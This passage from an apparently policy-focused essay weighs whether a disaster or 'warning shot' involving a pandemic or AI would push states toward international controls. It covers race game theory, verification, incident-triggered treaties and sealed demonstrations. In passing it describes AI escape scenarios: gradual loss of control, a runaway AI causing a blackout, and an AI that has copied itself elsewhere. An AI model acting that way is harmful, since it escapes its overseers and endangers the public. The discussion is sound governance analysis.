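An epidemic would harm all the great powers, but proving that someone had made the pathogen might take years, and AI's part in designing it might leave no trace. How likely states would be to delegate power to the United Nations would depend on who turned out to be responsible.

If terrorists claimed the attack and investigators confirmed their claim, the Council could quickly require every country to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Inspectors could check compliance by placing disguised orders. When MIT researchers did this with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Governments might also strengthen the procedure that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate the alleged use of biological weapons. Investigators currently need the host country's permission to enter.

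If a great power's laboratory were suspected of causing an outbreak, its government would probably refuse access, as China did over COVID-19, and other governments might take the refusal as an admission of guilt. They would close borders and compete for vaccines. Some might expand secret biodefence work, which would look like a weapons programme to their rivals. In that case, states seem likely to agree to a mild standard for laboratories at most.

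#### An AI disaster

An AI disaster might kill many people directly, or it might shut down electricity or payments for weeks. It could also lack a single dramatic moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that people will lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly, so officials may get used to the early stages.

Computer records could make the cause of an AI disaster clearer than that of an epidemic, if the company had kept them and would share them. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that it may be hard to say whether the AI system, its user or its maker was to blame. A government might also mistake a blackout caused by a runaway AI system for a rival's attack and retaliate.

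*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would not end a race between two AI powers. In an example with invented numbers, winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth nothing, and the race ends in a disaster that subtracts 60 from each side's result whoever wins. The winner ends up with 40 and the loser with −60. If a warning shot convinces both sides that the disaster would subtract 90, they expect 10 for winning and −90 for losing. The gap is still 100, so each side has as much reason to win as before.

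A warning shot can make an AI race worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. If it expects the disaster to do 100 units of damage, building the AI first reduces the average damage by 20 units. If a warning shot raises its estimate to 500, building first reduces the average damage by 100 units, and the race speeds up.

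This argument is based only on the difference between winning and losing. If both sides could stop, and each could verify that the other had, they would compare racing with stopping. In the first example, an even chance of winning is worth −10 on average before the warning shot and −40 after it, while stopping is worth 0, so the warning shot makes stopping more attractive. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether verification works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a case, in which people contain a dangerous AI system and the United States and China then limit new training runs. It presents this scenario as plausible, not as a prediction.

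The two governments would probably start by reporting incidents to each other and perhaps inspecting each other's largest data centres. An international agency might later become responsible for investigating accidents. Anything further would require the two governments to give up part of a lead they value highly. National controls are more likely at first, including a government takeover of the leading laboratories, which would place their work under military secrecy. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, cautions against using warnings about AI as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with China.

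Forecasters have not expected a single event to change much. Traders on *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, at one point put the chance that a warning shot would make several leading AI companies turn sharply towards safety at 18 percent. The market had only a few dozen traders, and its question was about companies, which can change course faster than governments can.

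### Planning for a warning shot

The argument for planning ahead is that, as Kingdon observed, windows for policy change are short. If a disaster makes governments willing to accept something new for only a few months, they should not spend those months arguing about definitions. A draft treaty, a list of trained investigators and an agreed way to share evidence cost very little to prepare beforehand.

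Researchers have begun to study this for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions, such as which events would convince which decision makers, and how the world would shut down an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) looks at how other fields decide when to act. Aviation rules, for instance, require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, so that airlines learn from them.

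Governments could also agree now on what they would do if a specified event happened later. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked roughly this way. Governments might find such an agreement easier than accepting limits today, because nobody yet knows whose company or laboratory will be at fault. But a rule that depends on incidents gives people a reason to hide or cause them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if a treaty would relax its limits after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could arrange an incident. It adds that a quiet period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

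The strongest reason to act on existing evidence is that the first disaster may be so large that nobody can use its lessons. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act on that evidence instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Small disasters have the opposite drawback, because people get used to them. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, and few of them affected policy. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes and found much less interest during and after the COVID-19 pandemic than before. Searches are a crude measure, and hurricanes differ in strength and in where they land, but the result fits the idea that people can worry about only so much.

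Fear can also produce bad rules, as when governments misused resolution 1373 against domestic opponents. According to research listed on Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, the United States' focus on homeland security after September 11 drew attention away from natural disasters and weakened the government's ability to manage them, which became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Writing rules in calm times and giving them an expiry date would reduce this danger, though governments sometimes extend such rules, as they did with the committee on resolution 1540.

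The executive who spoke to Russell was predicting a disaster, not wishing for one. Hoping for a disaster means hoping that strangers will die to bring about a policy that probably would not follow, judging by the record since 1945. Causing one would be murder, and Turchin is right to reject it.

A safer alternative is to demonstrate the danger under controlled conditions, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests studying. A laboratory could show officials from several countries what an AI system does in a sealed test. Officials may find a test less convincing than a blackout, but their own experts can repeat it until the officials agree on what caused the result.
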